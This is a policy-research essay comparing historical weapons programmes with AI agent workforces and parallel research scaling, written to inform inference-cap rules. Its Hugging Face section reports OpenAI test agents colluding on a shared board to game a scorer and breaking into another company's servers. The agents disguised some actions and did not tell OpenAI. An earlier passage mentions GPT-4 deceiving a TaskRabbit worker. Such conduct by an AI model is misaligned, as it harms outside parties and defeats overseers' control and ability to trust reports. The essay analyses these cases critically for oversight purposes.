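Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, ran chemical and biological weapons programmes without state support. In 1995 it had around 10,000 followers in Japan, many businesses and a core of university-trained scientists. Common estimates give the chemical programme about 80 people and $30 million, while the biological programme had a much smaller team. The leaders hoped to cause mass deaths and take power.

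Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to build and use chemical and biological weapons largely failed. The group's chemical attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about 20 people and injured thousands, far fewer than it intended. Its biological attempts killed nobody, as far as investigators could tell. In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study based partly on prison interviews with former members, Danzig and colleagues found that the leader gave important jobs to trusted followers rather than the best-qualified ones. Fear of the police also disrupted the work, even before any arrests.

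Money and educated recruits were therefore not enough, but this is only partly reassuring. Danzig and colleagues compare such groups' repeated attempts to Russian roulette, in which several harmless tries are little evidence that the next will be harmless. Aum also operated freely for years in a country with a capable police force.

| Project | People at or near peak | Years | Cost | Outcome | Main limits |
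|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,310 | 1942–1945 | $1.9 billion | three bombs exploded | factories, skilled trades |
| Los Alamos alone | about 3,800 | 1943–1945 | $74 million | bomb designs | specialists, materials |
| Radiation Laboratory | about 3,900 | 1940–1945 | most of $117 million | about 100 radar systems | skilled staff |
| Biopreparat | 30,000–40,000 | 1970s–1992 | part of about $1 billion a year | large capacity, never used in war | secrecy, management |
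| South Africa (Armscor staff) | 300 | 1970s–1989 | about 800 million rand, whole programme | six bombs | materials |
| Iraq | 7,000–20,000 | 1981–1991 | $1–10 billion | no bomb | factories, management |
| Aum Shinrikyo's chemical programme | about 80 | 1990s | about $30 million | about 20 deaths | practical skill, secrecy |

The last column is a judgement, and most of the projects had several problems at once, but no row lists a shortage of ideas first. Size is also a poor guide to the outcome, since Iraq's programme was at least twenty times as large as Armscor's team and achieved less. That comparison makes South Africa look more efficient than it was, because Iraq's figure includes the people who tried to enrich uranium and Armscor's does not.

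### Failed projects and missing records

The Manhattan Project was the only atomic bomb effort to succeed in the Second World War, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). French scientists did important early research before Germany occupied their country. Britain made major theoretical contributions but lacked the resources for a full programme while it was fighting to survive, so it sent its scientists to join the American one. Germany's scientists understood much of the physics, but Wellerstein thinks they never came close to a bomb because they never moved from laboratory research to industrial production.

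Later records also give little support to the idea that a certain number of people guarantees a bomb. In *Botching the Bomb*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012) counted seven countries that started dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970 and ten that started them later. All seven early projects succeeded, but only three of the later ten had done so when he wrote. The early group must leave out wartime Germany, whose project failed, which shows how easily a list of past projects can omit failures.

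Failed projects also leave less complete records. Outsiders know a lot about Iraq's programme because inspectors went in after a war, and about Aum's because the police arrested its members. A government that quietly gave up has little reason to publish its staff numbers. Small projects that succeeded may still be secret, so the table may omit small successes as well as failures. South Africa's team of a few hundred would be missing if de Klerk had not disclosed the programme.

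Even the record of the Manhattan Project is lopsided. The official account released in 1945 concentrated on physics, because physicists around the world already knew much of it, and left out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. Wellerstein thinks this helped create the popular belief that a few brilliant scientists built the bomb. A benchmark based on that belief would greatly overstate what several thousand AI researchers could do on their own.

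### Skills that are hard to write down

AI agents that exist only as software could fill the research, design and planning jobs in these projects. In the Manhattan Project, those were at most about 10,000 of 125,000 jobs. Software could not have poured the concrete, wired the plants or handled the materials. So even if an inference cap permits many more AI workers than the Manhattan Project had people, they could not repeat the project without a physical workforce.

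Work on tacit knowledge strengthens this argument. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term for skills that people have but cannot fully put into words, such as riding a bicycle. In a 1974 study, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. He found that none succeeded from written instructions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, and even then some failed at first.

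Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi extended the idea to the bomb in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), for which they interviewed American weapons designers. They point out that later programmes took longer than the Manhattan Project even though their scientists knew a bomb would work. Britain needed more than five years, from 1947 to 1952, although it had scientists at Los Alamos during the war. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that these programmes should have been much faster if explicit knowledge were enough. They suggest that nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented" if the people with the necessary experience died without training successors.

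The delays have other possible causes. Britain was nearly bankrupt after the war and had to build its own plants, so its five years cannot be attributed to missing tacit knowledge alone. Manufacturers also build equipment that lets beginners do work that once took skilled hands. The need for tacit knowledge therefore slows newcomers by an amount that depends on the field and can change within a few years.

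AI models have also learned some knowledge that specialists thought was hard to find in writing. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025), which covers practical laboratory problems, expert virologists answered about 22% of questions in their own fields correctly, and OpenAI's o3 about 44%. But knowing the answer doesn't guarantee being able to use it in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the Internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

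That experiment is good evidence about the models of summer 2025 and novices with eight weeks to practise. Current models are much stronger, and experienced technicians might benefit more from their advice than beginners did. Collins's laser builders also learned from people who watched them work and corrected them. An AI that could see the bench through a camera might do some of this, which it could not do through text alone.

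### Hired people, contractors and robots

The main reply to the physical objection is that AI workers without bodies could still hire people, direct contractors or control robots. The Manhattan Project offers some support for this, since most of its workers did not know they were helping to make a bomb. At Oak Ridge, young women with no scientific training ran the controls of a uranium plant, and in a contest they produced more than the scientists who had developed it. Large numbers of ordinary people can carry out a plan that only a few understand, if the planners can break it into jobs each person can learn.

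The people at Oak Ridge worked alongside experienced supervisors, and the planners depended on the contractors' judgement as well as their labour. DuPont's engineers built spare capacity into Hanford's first reactor that some physicists considered unnecessary. When the reactor unexpectedly shut down in 1944, operators used that capacity to get it running again. An AI with only the physicists' knowledge would have needed contractors willing to overrule it.

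The project also had the powers of a government at war. It could take workers from other employers, keep key staff out of the draft and get priority for scarce materials. An AI workforce that served a company or a small group would have to pay market prices and give suppliers a plausible reason for its orders. Iraq bought a good deal of equipment from European companies in the 1980s, some of which did not ask what it was for. But Iraq was a state with oil money and diplomatic cover.

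Direct evidence that AI can recruit people for physical or deceptive work is thin. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to persuade a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Researchers helped the model use the site, and the job took one person a few moments. The idea that AI could recruit thousands of builders and technicians over several years is conjecture. Doing so discreetly would probably be hard, judging by the records of the Manhattan Project, which had to send recruiters across the country and build whole towns, including Oak Ridge, which had about 75,000 residents by 1945.

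A large physical workforce makes a project easier to detect, but does not guarantee detection. Iraq, South Africa and the Soviet Union all hid important parts of their programmes for years on territory they controlled, where foreign inspectors needed permission to enter. Aum had no such protection, and its fear of the police slowed it down but did not stop it in time.

The best evidence on robots comes from laboratories that were already automated. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, where it designed about 36,000 experiments and cut the cost of a common method of making proteins by 40%. People still prepared the supplies and loaded the machines. The experiments were harmless. The laboratory's owner chose to give the model access, so a company in the same position could refuse dangerous requests or check who had sent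 them.

It is much more speculative that robots could soon replace the electricians, pipefitters and machinists whom the Manhattan Project struggled to find. Such workers deal with unfamiliar spaces and unexpected faults. Factories would also have to make robots capable of building a plant, and a workforce of software agents would have to buy, steal or build those robots before it could direct any physical labour.

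## Records of AI agents working in large numbers

Companies already run thousands of AI agents at once on jobs that need only a computer. Researchers can use these companies' records to check how much skilled labour N AI workers supply, instead of assuming that it equals the labour of N people. Two cases from 2026 left unusually detailed records. In one, agents worked for Anthropic's staff. In the other, OpenAI agents broke into another company without being told to.

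### Agent hours at Anthropic

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, compared the hours that people and AI agents worked at the company. By August, agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to Park's (2026) Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*.

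An agent hour in these figures is an hour an agent spends generating output or using tools in a session that an employee started. Hours worked by subagents, which are helpers the agent starts, also count, so a single request that keeps ten subagents busy for an hour adds ten agent hours. For people, the researchers multiplied headcount by 40 hours a week. Anthropic's staff may well work longer, and at 60 hours a week the ratio of six would fall to four.

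The August ratio leaves out agents that run entirely on their own, so total agent hours were higher. With those agents included, agent hours first passed human hours in March, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relies on the Guardian, gives May instead, perhaps because employee-directed agents alone passed human hours that month.

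Waiting makes the ratio harder to interpret. About 80% of the time in interactive sessions went by while an agent waited for a person, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. The researchers excluded waits longer than 30 minutes from the agent hours, but it is unclear how they treated shorter ones. In the worst case, where 80% of the counted hours were also waiting, agents would have worked only

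6 × 0.2 = 1.2

hours for every employee hour.

Quiroz-Gutierrez puts Anthropic's staff at more than 3,500, while the company's share filing gives about 5,300 for the end of September. If the ratio of six is right, the agents would have worked 3,500 × 40 × 6 = 840,000 hours a week with 3,500 employees, or about 1.27 million with 5,300. Over a 168-hour week, that is an average of 5,000 to 7,600 agents running at once, roughly the number of people in the US Cyber Mission Force.

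### Agents, agent hours and worker-equivalents

Worker-equivalents depend on how much useful work the agents do, so 5,000 agents running at once may equal more or fewer than 5,000 people. An agent can spend an hour on an approach that fails, or finish in ten minutes what would take a person all day. Agent hours also include time when a tool is running, such as during a long software test.

The study's figures allow a rough conversion. Its researchers calculated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write, assuming 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token. For engineering and research, a week's output would take 424 hours to read, according to Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*. Working backwards gives

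424 × 60 × 250 / 0.75 ≈ 8.5 million tokens

a week for each person. GPT-5 used 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a day's worth of software work in Epoch AI's estimate, or 4 million to 40 million for a five-day week. On that basis, each engineer or researcher had the help of 0.2 to 2 extra workers. Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 tokens a day would make it about 3. Anthropic's models may need more or fewer tokens than GPT-5 for the same job, but the result is still far below 19.

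| Measure | What it counts | Anthropic in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | copies running at once | about 5,000 to 7,600 on average |
| Agent hours | time that agents spend running | 6 per employee hour, 19 in research |
| Worker-equivalents | human work that agents could replace | roughly 0.2 to 3 per engineer or researcher |

A more direct method is to estimate how long a person would have taken to produce what the agents produced. METR tried this in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). One AI model shortened the records of coding sessions, and another estimated the hours that an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for the successful results. Unlike a count of agent hours, this estimate deliberately excludes failed tasks and work that agents do only to organise themselves, such as configuring subagents.

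Anthropic's measures of output rose a lot, though by less than the research ratio might suggest. Commits (saved changes to code) per engineer were 5.1 times as high as in December 2025. To separate the effect of AI from the company's rapid growth, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and followed the same people over time. The adopters added much more code afterwards. According to Park, developers deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code written by people.

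These results are good evidence that agents increase the amount of code, but weaker evidence that they increase useful work by as much. As Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) notes, the study cautions that more code is not necessarily better code, and that engineers did not adopt the tools at random. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* argues that code from agents is generally sloppier and that often nobody, including the AI, understands it well. Even so, people might not delete such code within the 90 days that Anthropic's comparison covered. The essay adds that unreliable code does little harm in much of AI research, because researchers mostly run small, self-contained experiments.

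If an agent hour were worth as much as a human hour, a ratio of 19 to one would mean that agents did 95% of Anthropic's research. Yet Claude led only 26% of the company's AI research and development in August (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The two numbers measure different things, since people can lead a project in which agents do most of the labour. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it wants labs to publish three measures: the share of research done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how labs divide their computing power. For a regulator, the share of research that AI leads is probably more informative than agent hours.

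In one research project reported by gentic.news, Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap in 800 compute-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the same gap in a week. If the researchers worked 40 hours each and a compute-hour is roughly an agent hour, the agents used ten times as many hours and closed about four times as much of the gap. An agent hour would then be worth a little less than half a human hour. But the people might have needed much longer than four weeks to match the agents, or might never have matched them, and in that case no ratio of agent hours to human hours would be right.

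### Human attention as the limit

Anthropic's engineers would need 424 hours, or two and a half weeks without sleep, to read one week of their agents' output. Finance and accounting staff would need 43 hours, legal and policy staff 26, and marketing staff 12. Employees therefore build tools to monitor agents, or have one agent check another. The share of Claude sessions devoted to such "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%, and reached 29% in the infrastructure teams.

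Agents add to the problem when they ask for help without making clear how urgent it is. One engineer compared them to children who raise as much alarm over an unopened juice box as over a cut finger. Managers also now put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently when hiring, and the share of junior people among new technical staff fell from 27% to 9%.

A shortage of human attention could limit an AI workforce long before an inference cap does. If Anthropic ran the 6 million AI workers estimated for a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, each of its employees would have to supervise between 1,100 and 1,700 of them. But this limit applies mainly to operators who want to know what their agents are doing. For example, a criminal who needs only one of a thousand break-in attempts to succeed can ignore the failures.

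An agent waiting for a person is also less wasteful than an idle employee, because it performs almost no computation and so costs little and hardly counts towards a cap on FLOP/s. Hochstein points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

The need for human judgement may be shrinking too. In tests on real research sessions, Anthropic's best model chose a better next step than the human had in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. The company expects that firms of 100 people will probably do the work of more than 10,000. Anthropic has an interest in that prediction, and researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the motives behind its workforce study, which came out shortly before the company planned to sell shares. However, the finding that people cannot keep up with their agents is not especially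 flattering to Anthropic.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents organised themselves without a human supervisor. The company had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit flaws in software, and each agent was supposed to work alone. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent model that OpenAI had not released. The main account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control.

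Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of them set up a message board that others could find. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Most of this traffic was about how to make the automated scorer pass them on tasks they could not solve.

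The agents developed a division of labour. Axios reported in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* that the founder of the board handed its notes to a successor with a larger computing budget. The successor sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that started with the successor. Other agents maintained shared tools. Recruiters persuaded agents that were low on budget to run experiments that would probably ruin their own test results but teach the group something.

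The agents also had management problems. The coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts", and agents adopted commands such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another's work. The commands did not always work, and some joint projects broke down in conflict.

The agents targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for information about how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July one agent found a weakness in the company's systems, and another confirmed it. Hundreds then stopped their other work and joined in. That afternoon an agent got its own code running on Hugging Face's servers, and the group moved further into the company's systems. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period quickly joined the attack. About 700 took part in total. By the morning of 12 July many of the agents' runs had ended,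 including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified, and the attack faded.

The break-in succeeded, but it gave the agents nothing useful for fooling the scorer. They had worked out the answers to their tasks within hours of setting up the board, but did not submit them because they assumed the scorer would check how the agents had found them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check. Hundreds of agents thus spent days on a problem that did not exist. Adding more agents did not correct the mistake, because newcomers picked it up from the board.

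Even so, Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. Some agents gave up their own chances of success to collect information about the scorer for the group, a sacrifice that few human organisations could ask of their members so often.

Only a few of the 1,200 agents considered telling OpenAI what was happening, and none did, according to Axios. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on because their peers were doing it. But one agent declined to delete or restart Hugging Face's infrastructure because of the ethical risks, and another dropped a plan to email a real person after a peer objected. Refusal and whistleblowing, which Davidson and colleagues describe as a human check, were nearly absent.

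### What the investigators could examine

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded what individual agents did and how they reasoned. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their data lacked a small part of the communication, and in about 7% of the transcripts agents had disguised their actions, though only on a small scale.

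OpenAI set limits on the inquiry and could remove confidential information. The inquiry excluded earlier incidents during training and a later breach of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI's own published report drew partly on the investigators' findings, but they did not see it beforehand or check its claims. The investigators took no payment. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the cuts they mention.

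The figures of 1,200 and 700 agents are probably about right, because they are based on a large record of messages. The account of which agents led the work and why others followed depends more on the AI analysis and could be wrong in places.

### Seven hundred agents in human terms

The most intense part of the attack lasted about a day. If all 700 agents had worked for the full 24 hours, and each hour had been worth a human hour, they would have supplied

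700 × 24 = 16,800 hours,

or about eight years of work for one person. That is more than Symantec's estimate for Stuxnet's core developers and less than Schouwenberg's. People working eight-hour shifts would have needed 2,100 shifts to do it in the same day.

This probably far overestimates the useful labour. Many agents joined late, hundreds were trying similar things at once, and a few made the discoveries that mattered. Lapsus$ got into Microsoft and Nvidia with a handful of people, so ten skilled hackers could plausibly have broken into Hugging Face in a few weeks, which would be less than one worker-year. The 700 agents may therefore have done the work of anything from a small gang, judged by results, to a few thousand people working for a day, judged by hours.

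The attack would have come nowhere near the proposed inference cap. Suppose each agent wrote 100 tokens a second on a model that needs 600 billion FLOP per token, the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5. The 700 agents would then have used

700 × 100 × 6 × 10^11 ≈ 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s,

or less than a two-thousandth of the cap. Agents also have to process the text they read, and the unreleased model may have been larger than GPT-5. But even at twenty times this rate, they would have stayed below the 10^18 FLOP/s at which Aguirre's proposal requires reporting.

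### What the incident suggests about a threshold

It would be a mistake to conclude that 700 agents is the number at which AI becomes dangerous. Most of them joined after one agent had already found the way in. A larger number of agents mattered earlier on, because it gave the group more chances to find something. If each agent has an independent one in a thousand chance of discovering a weakness, ten agents have about a 1% chance between them, while 1,200 have

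1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70%.

Once AI agents can communicate, only one needs to make a discovery for all of them to use it. This kind of danger rises gradually with the number of agents, and falls if they are less capable or cannot communicate.

The case poses a serious problem for rules that depend on which agents are connected. OpenAI had launched what it thought were tens of thousands of separate agents. Under Aguirre's causal definition, about 1,200 of them became one system as soon as they began to read one another's messages, though the company had not intended this. An operator could therefore honestly but wrongly report that every system it runs is tiny. Regulators would need either to check that agents are isolated or to apply the cap to everything an operator runs.

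A single intrusion into a technology company is limited evidence about harder targets, such as a military network. But these agents were trying to pass a test. An operator who wanted to do damage could choose the target, correct the agents' mistaken assumptions and keep the coordinators running for longer than a weekend.

### Whether agents have made AI research faster

If large numbers of agents add a lot of research labour, AI progress should have accelerated in 2026. The evidence from the labs is mixed. Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, which fits Anthropic's finding that human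 attention is the limit. When Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, DeepMind credited extra computing power and investment.

A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's current chief, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements may be compatible. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could contribute a great deal without making progress any faster than before. He may also have been thinking of newer models than those in the October report. An index tracked over time is better evidence than a remark in an interview, though it depends on which abilities the lab chose to include.

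OpenAI's data support the opposite conclusion. In November it published the history of its models' pretraining loss on its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from a model's size and training data, would have suggested a slowdown.

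A sevenfold change is too large to dismiss, but it is unclear from the data how much of it came from AI agents, because more chips, better training data or ideas from human researchers could also have lowered the loss. A loss that falls seven times faster also does not mean that models become useful seven times faster. OpenAI expected AI's biggest contribution to come later, and wrote that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably begin in 2027.

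## Experiments and economic models on adding more workers

The labs' records do not show how much extra workers add, but every comparison between a number of AI workers and an organisation's staff depends on an assumption about this. If output grows in proportion to the number of workers, a fleet of AI agents a hundred times as large as a lab's research staff would be a hundred times as productive. But the fleet might hardly outperform the lab if most of the agents repeat one another's work.

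Economists often treat the output of N researchers as proportional to N^λ, where the exponent λ (lambda) reflects how well the work can be shared out. At λ = 1, output rises in step with the number of workers. At λ = 0.5, 100 times the workers give

100^0.5 = 10

times the output. The usual reason for a λ below 1 is duplicated work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

| λ | Output from 100 times the workers | Output from 1,000 times the workers |
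|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 times | 6 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.75 | 32 times | 178 times |
| 1 | 100 times | 1,000 times |

Under a cap, where operators can trade numbers for speed, a low λ favours fewer, faster workers. At λ = 0.5, an operator with 1,000 agents would get up to 100 times the output by running them 100 times as fast, but only 10 times the output by increasing their number to 100,000 at the original speed. However, hardware limits how fast a single agent can run, and fast agents still have to wait for experiments.

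### Coding teams of up to 16 workers

One of the most detailed experiments on team size is reported in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, October 2026), from the research lab of the AI company Cohere. It tested teams on ProgramBench, a set of 200 programming tasks. In each task, agents get a program that they can run but not read, along with its manual, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests score the result. A lead agent splits up the job, assigns parts to workers and combines their results. The main models were three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6: Sol, the strongest, followed by Terra and the much cheaper Luna.

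Teams scored higher than single agents but cost much more. With the same detailed instructions, Sol scored 58 out of 100 alone and 63 as the leader of a team of Sols, which cost six to seven times as much. A team whose workers only explored the program and planned, while the lead wrote and checked all the code, matched that score at about half the first team's cost.

Samway and colleagues then raised the limit on workers from five to twenty. The average score changed by between −1.6 and +1.6 points across ten settings, and eight of the ten changes were small enough to be due to chance. Cost rose by 5% to 17% in seven settings. However, the leads started at most about three extra workers per task, mostly instead of giving new jobs to existing workers. The result therefore shows that the leads had little use for more than about eight workers, but not how well twenty would have performed.

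A separate test fixed the team size, with a Sol lead and 2, 4, 8 or 16 Luna workers. Adding planners kept raising the score, by 2.2 points in total between two workers and sixteen. Adding agents that wrote or checked code raised the score up to four workers, after which it levelled off or fell slightly.

These results follow from what each extra worker contributed. Every planner ran the original program about seven times, so sixteen planners told the lead far more about it than two did. Extra coders only split the same plan into smaller pieces, and the lead did no more final checking for sixteen pieces than for two. The coders were also weaker than the lead, so in a larger team the weaker model wrote more of the program. Samway and colleagues ran each fixed team size only once, so the small differences are uncertain.

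The skill of the agents could matter more than their number. A Terra lead with Luna workers scored 10% less than Sol working alone. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that teams of small models can beat a much larger one on tasks that require heavy tool use, but that the lead agent matters more than its workers.

Some models also manage workers poorly. Gemini 3.7 Flash delegated as readily as GPT-5.6 but gained nothing from it. Its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gained two or three points when it waited for its workers to finish. One model's result about team size may therefore not hold for the next model.

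### A test with 1,024 agents

The largest controlled test used no lead agent. In *Agensh*, a Microsoft Research study, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5.6 Sol agents choose their own jobs, announce them to the others and merge finished code into a shared version. Each group had six hours and no internet access. The tasks were the five hardest in ProgramBench, including Pandoc, which converts documents between formats. The table gives the share of hidden tests passed.

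| Agents | Average of the five tasks | Pandoc alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | not reported |
| 32 | 26.5% | not reported |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | not tested | 55.1% |

On Pandoc, the first 127 extra agents added 17 percentage points and the next 896 added only 4. But the tests a program passes last are probably the hardest, so the final 4 points may have taken more work than any 4 before them.

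Speed is a better measure of labour. On Pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests when Zhan and colleagues checked after 30 minutes, while 8 agents needed until the 90-minute check. Sixteen times the agents thus took about a third of the time, and

16^λ = 3

gives a λ of about 0.4. If that held for larger groups, 1,000 times the agents would be about 16 times as fast. This is a rough figure from one program and a few widely spaced checks, but it is one of very few that come from an experiment with a large number of agents.

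The bigger groups also developed ways of working that nobody had given them. In a group of 32, several agents had approved a piece of code, but when another agent found a case in which it failed, they withdrew their approval until its author fixed it. In a group of 1,024, some agents specialised in merging other agents' code, and agents that needed a merge would contact several specialists and use the first to respond. In Samway and colleagues' much smaller teams, letting agents message one another brought no benefit, perhaps because the lead could still keep track of the whole job.

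### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

All of these larger teams used more computation than a single agent. An operator already at an inference cap instead has to decide whether to divide a fixed amount of computation among more agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, with the same tools and computing budget for teams and single agents.

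The effect depended heavily on the task. Teams with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents can examine different parts of a question separately. Teams of equals did 9% better at searching the web. Every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%, at planning in a game, where each step depends on the ones before. The team members had to use part of their budget for messages, and none of them had all the information.

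Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains less than 40% of the variation in results. Sol already scored above 45 on ProgramBench and still gained from a team, although that team had several times the computation. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared single agents with three-part teams on equal budgets, in about 7,950 simulated conversations with airline, shop and telephone customers, and concluded that a single agent should be the default for such work.

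Experiments on older models found limits at even smaller sizes. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), accuracy on university physics questions peaked at two agents for one model and four for another. Such questions are short and have one right answer, so additional agents have little to do.

Extra computation can also go to waste when the number of agents stays the same. In *The Organization of Inference*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) doubled the token limit for a software-repair agent, and its success rate stayed at 59.6% because it had not been reaching the original limit. When a planning stage that could read the problem report was included, the same increase raised the success rate from 46% to 83%. How an operator organises the work can therefore matter more than how much computation a cap allows.

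A single λ cannot describe every task an AI workforce might do. A group breaking into a thousand unrelated networks could assign a few agents to each, so its output should grow almost in proportion to its size. The same goes for exploiting the thousands of machines that the NSA had broken into but lacked the staff to use. Extra workers should add much less when designing one weapon or one AI model, because that involves long chains of steps that depend on earlier ones.

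### Brooks's law and the size of research groups

Frederick Brooks, who managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project from colleagues who are already behind, and some tasks cannot be divided. Communication also grows faster than the team. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 people and 4,950 for 100.

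Brooks admitted that his law was a drastic simplification. In later computer simulations by Tarek Abdel-Hamid, extra staff always made a late project more expensive but did not always delay it further. The law is also about people who join late, so it has little bearing on a project that starts with a large team.

AI agents avoid much of the extra work that Brooks described. A new copy of a model already has the skills of the others and can read the project's notes in seconds. But adding copies doesn't make an indivisible task divisible, and each copy still has to avoid conflicts with work done by others.

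Research groups also show diminishing returns. In 2015 Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker studied the groups of 398 senior life scientists in Britain and found that groups twice as large published more, but less than twice as much. Even this may overstate the benefit of adding people, because successful scientists attract the money to hire more of them. In 2019 Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They found that small teams more often produced work that took a field in a new direction, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. Adding people to a team may therefore change the kind of research it does as well as the amount.

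Across a whole field, diminishing returns from adding researchers are hard to distinguish from the growing difficulty of the problems. Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Duplicated work may explain part of the increase, but the easy improvements have also run out.

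### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

Output proportional to N^λ has no upper limit, however small λ is. At λ = 0.5, a trillion times as many researchers would still make progress a million times as fast. Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, thinks this is implausible. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over.

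He argues that a field can use only so much research effort at any given time. The limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Either the number of researchers or this technology limits effective research effort, whichever is scarcer. If today's tools let 10,000 researchers work usefully on a problem, 6 million would achieve no more than 10,000 would.

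Part of the ceiling comes from steps that have to happen in order. A formula that the computer designer Gene Amdahl's work inspired shows how strongly they can bind. If a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence and the rest divides perfectly, N workers finish it

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/N)

times as fast as one. That is about 5 times for 10 workers, 9 times for 100 and never more than 10 times for any number. Training an AI model has many such steps, because each adjustment to its weights starts from the result of the one before. More chips let a lab run more experiments side by side, but they do much less to shorten the longest one.

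The ceiling can rise, since better tools for coordinating agents are themselves a product of research. Trammell distinguishes three cases for a world in which AI does all the research:

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows. The ceiling never matters, and progress accelerates as much as standard models predict.
2. It improves more slowly than the workforce grows, but faster than technology in general. Progress still accelerates without limit, but more slowly.
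3. It improves only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth. Automation may make progress faster, but progress does not keep accelerating.

Nobody knows which case applies to AI research. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as how to train NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficiently. Researchers could see at what size the extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. The fixed time limit separates the effect of group size from the growing difficulty of a long project.

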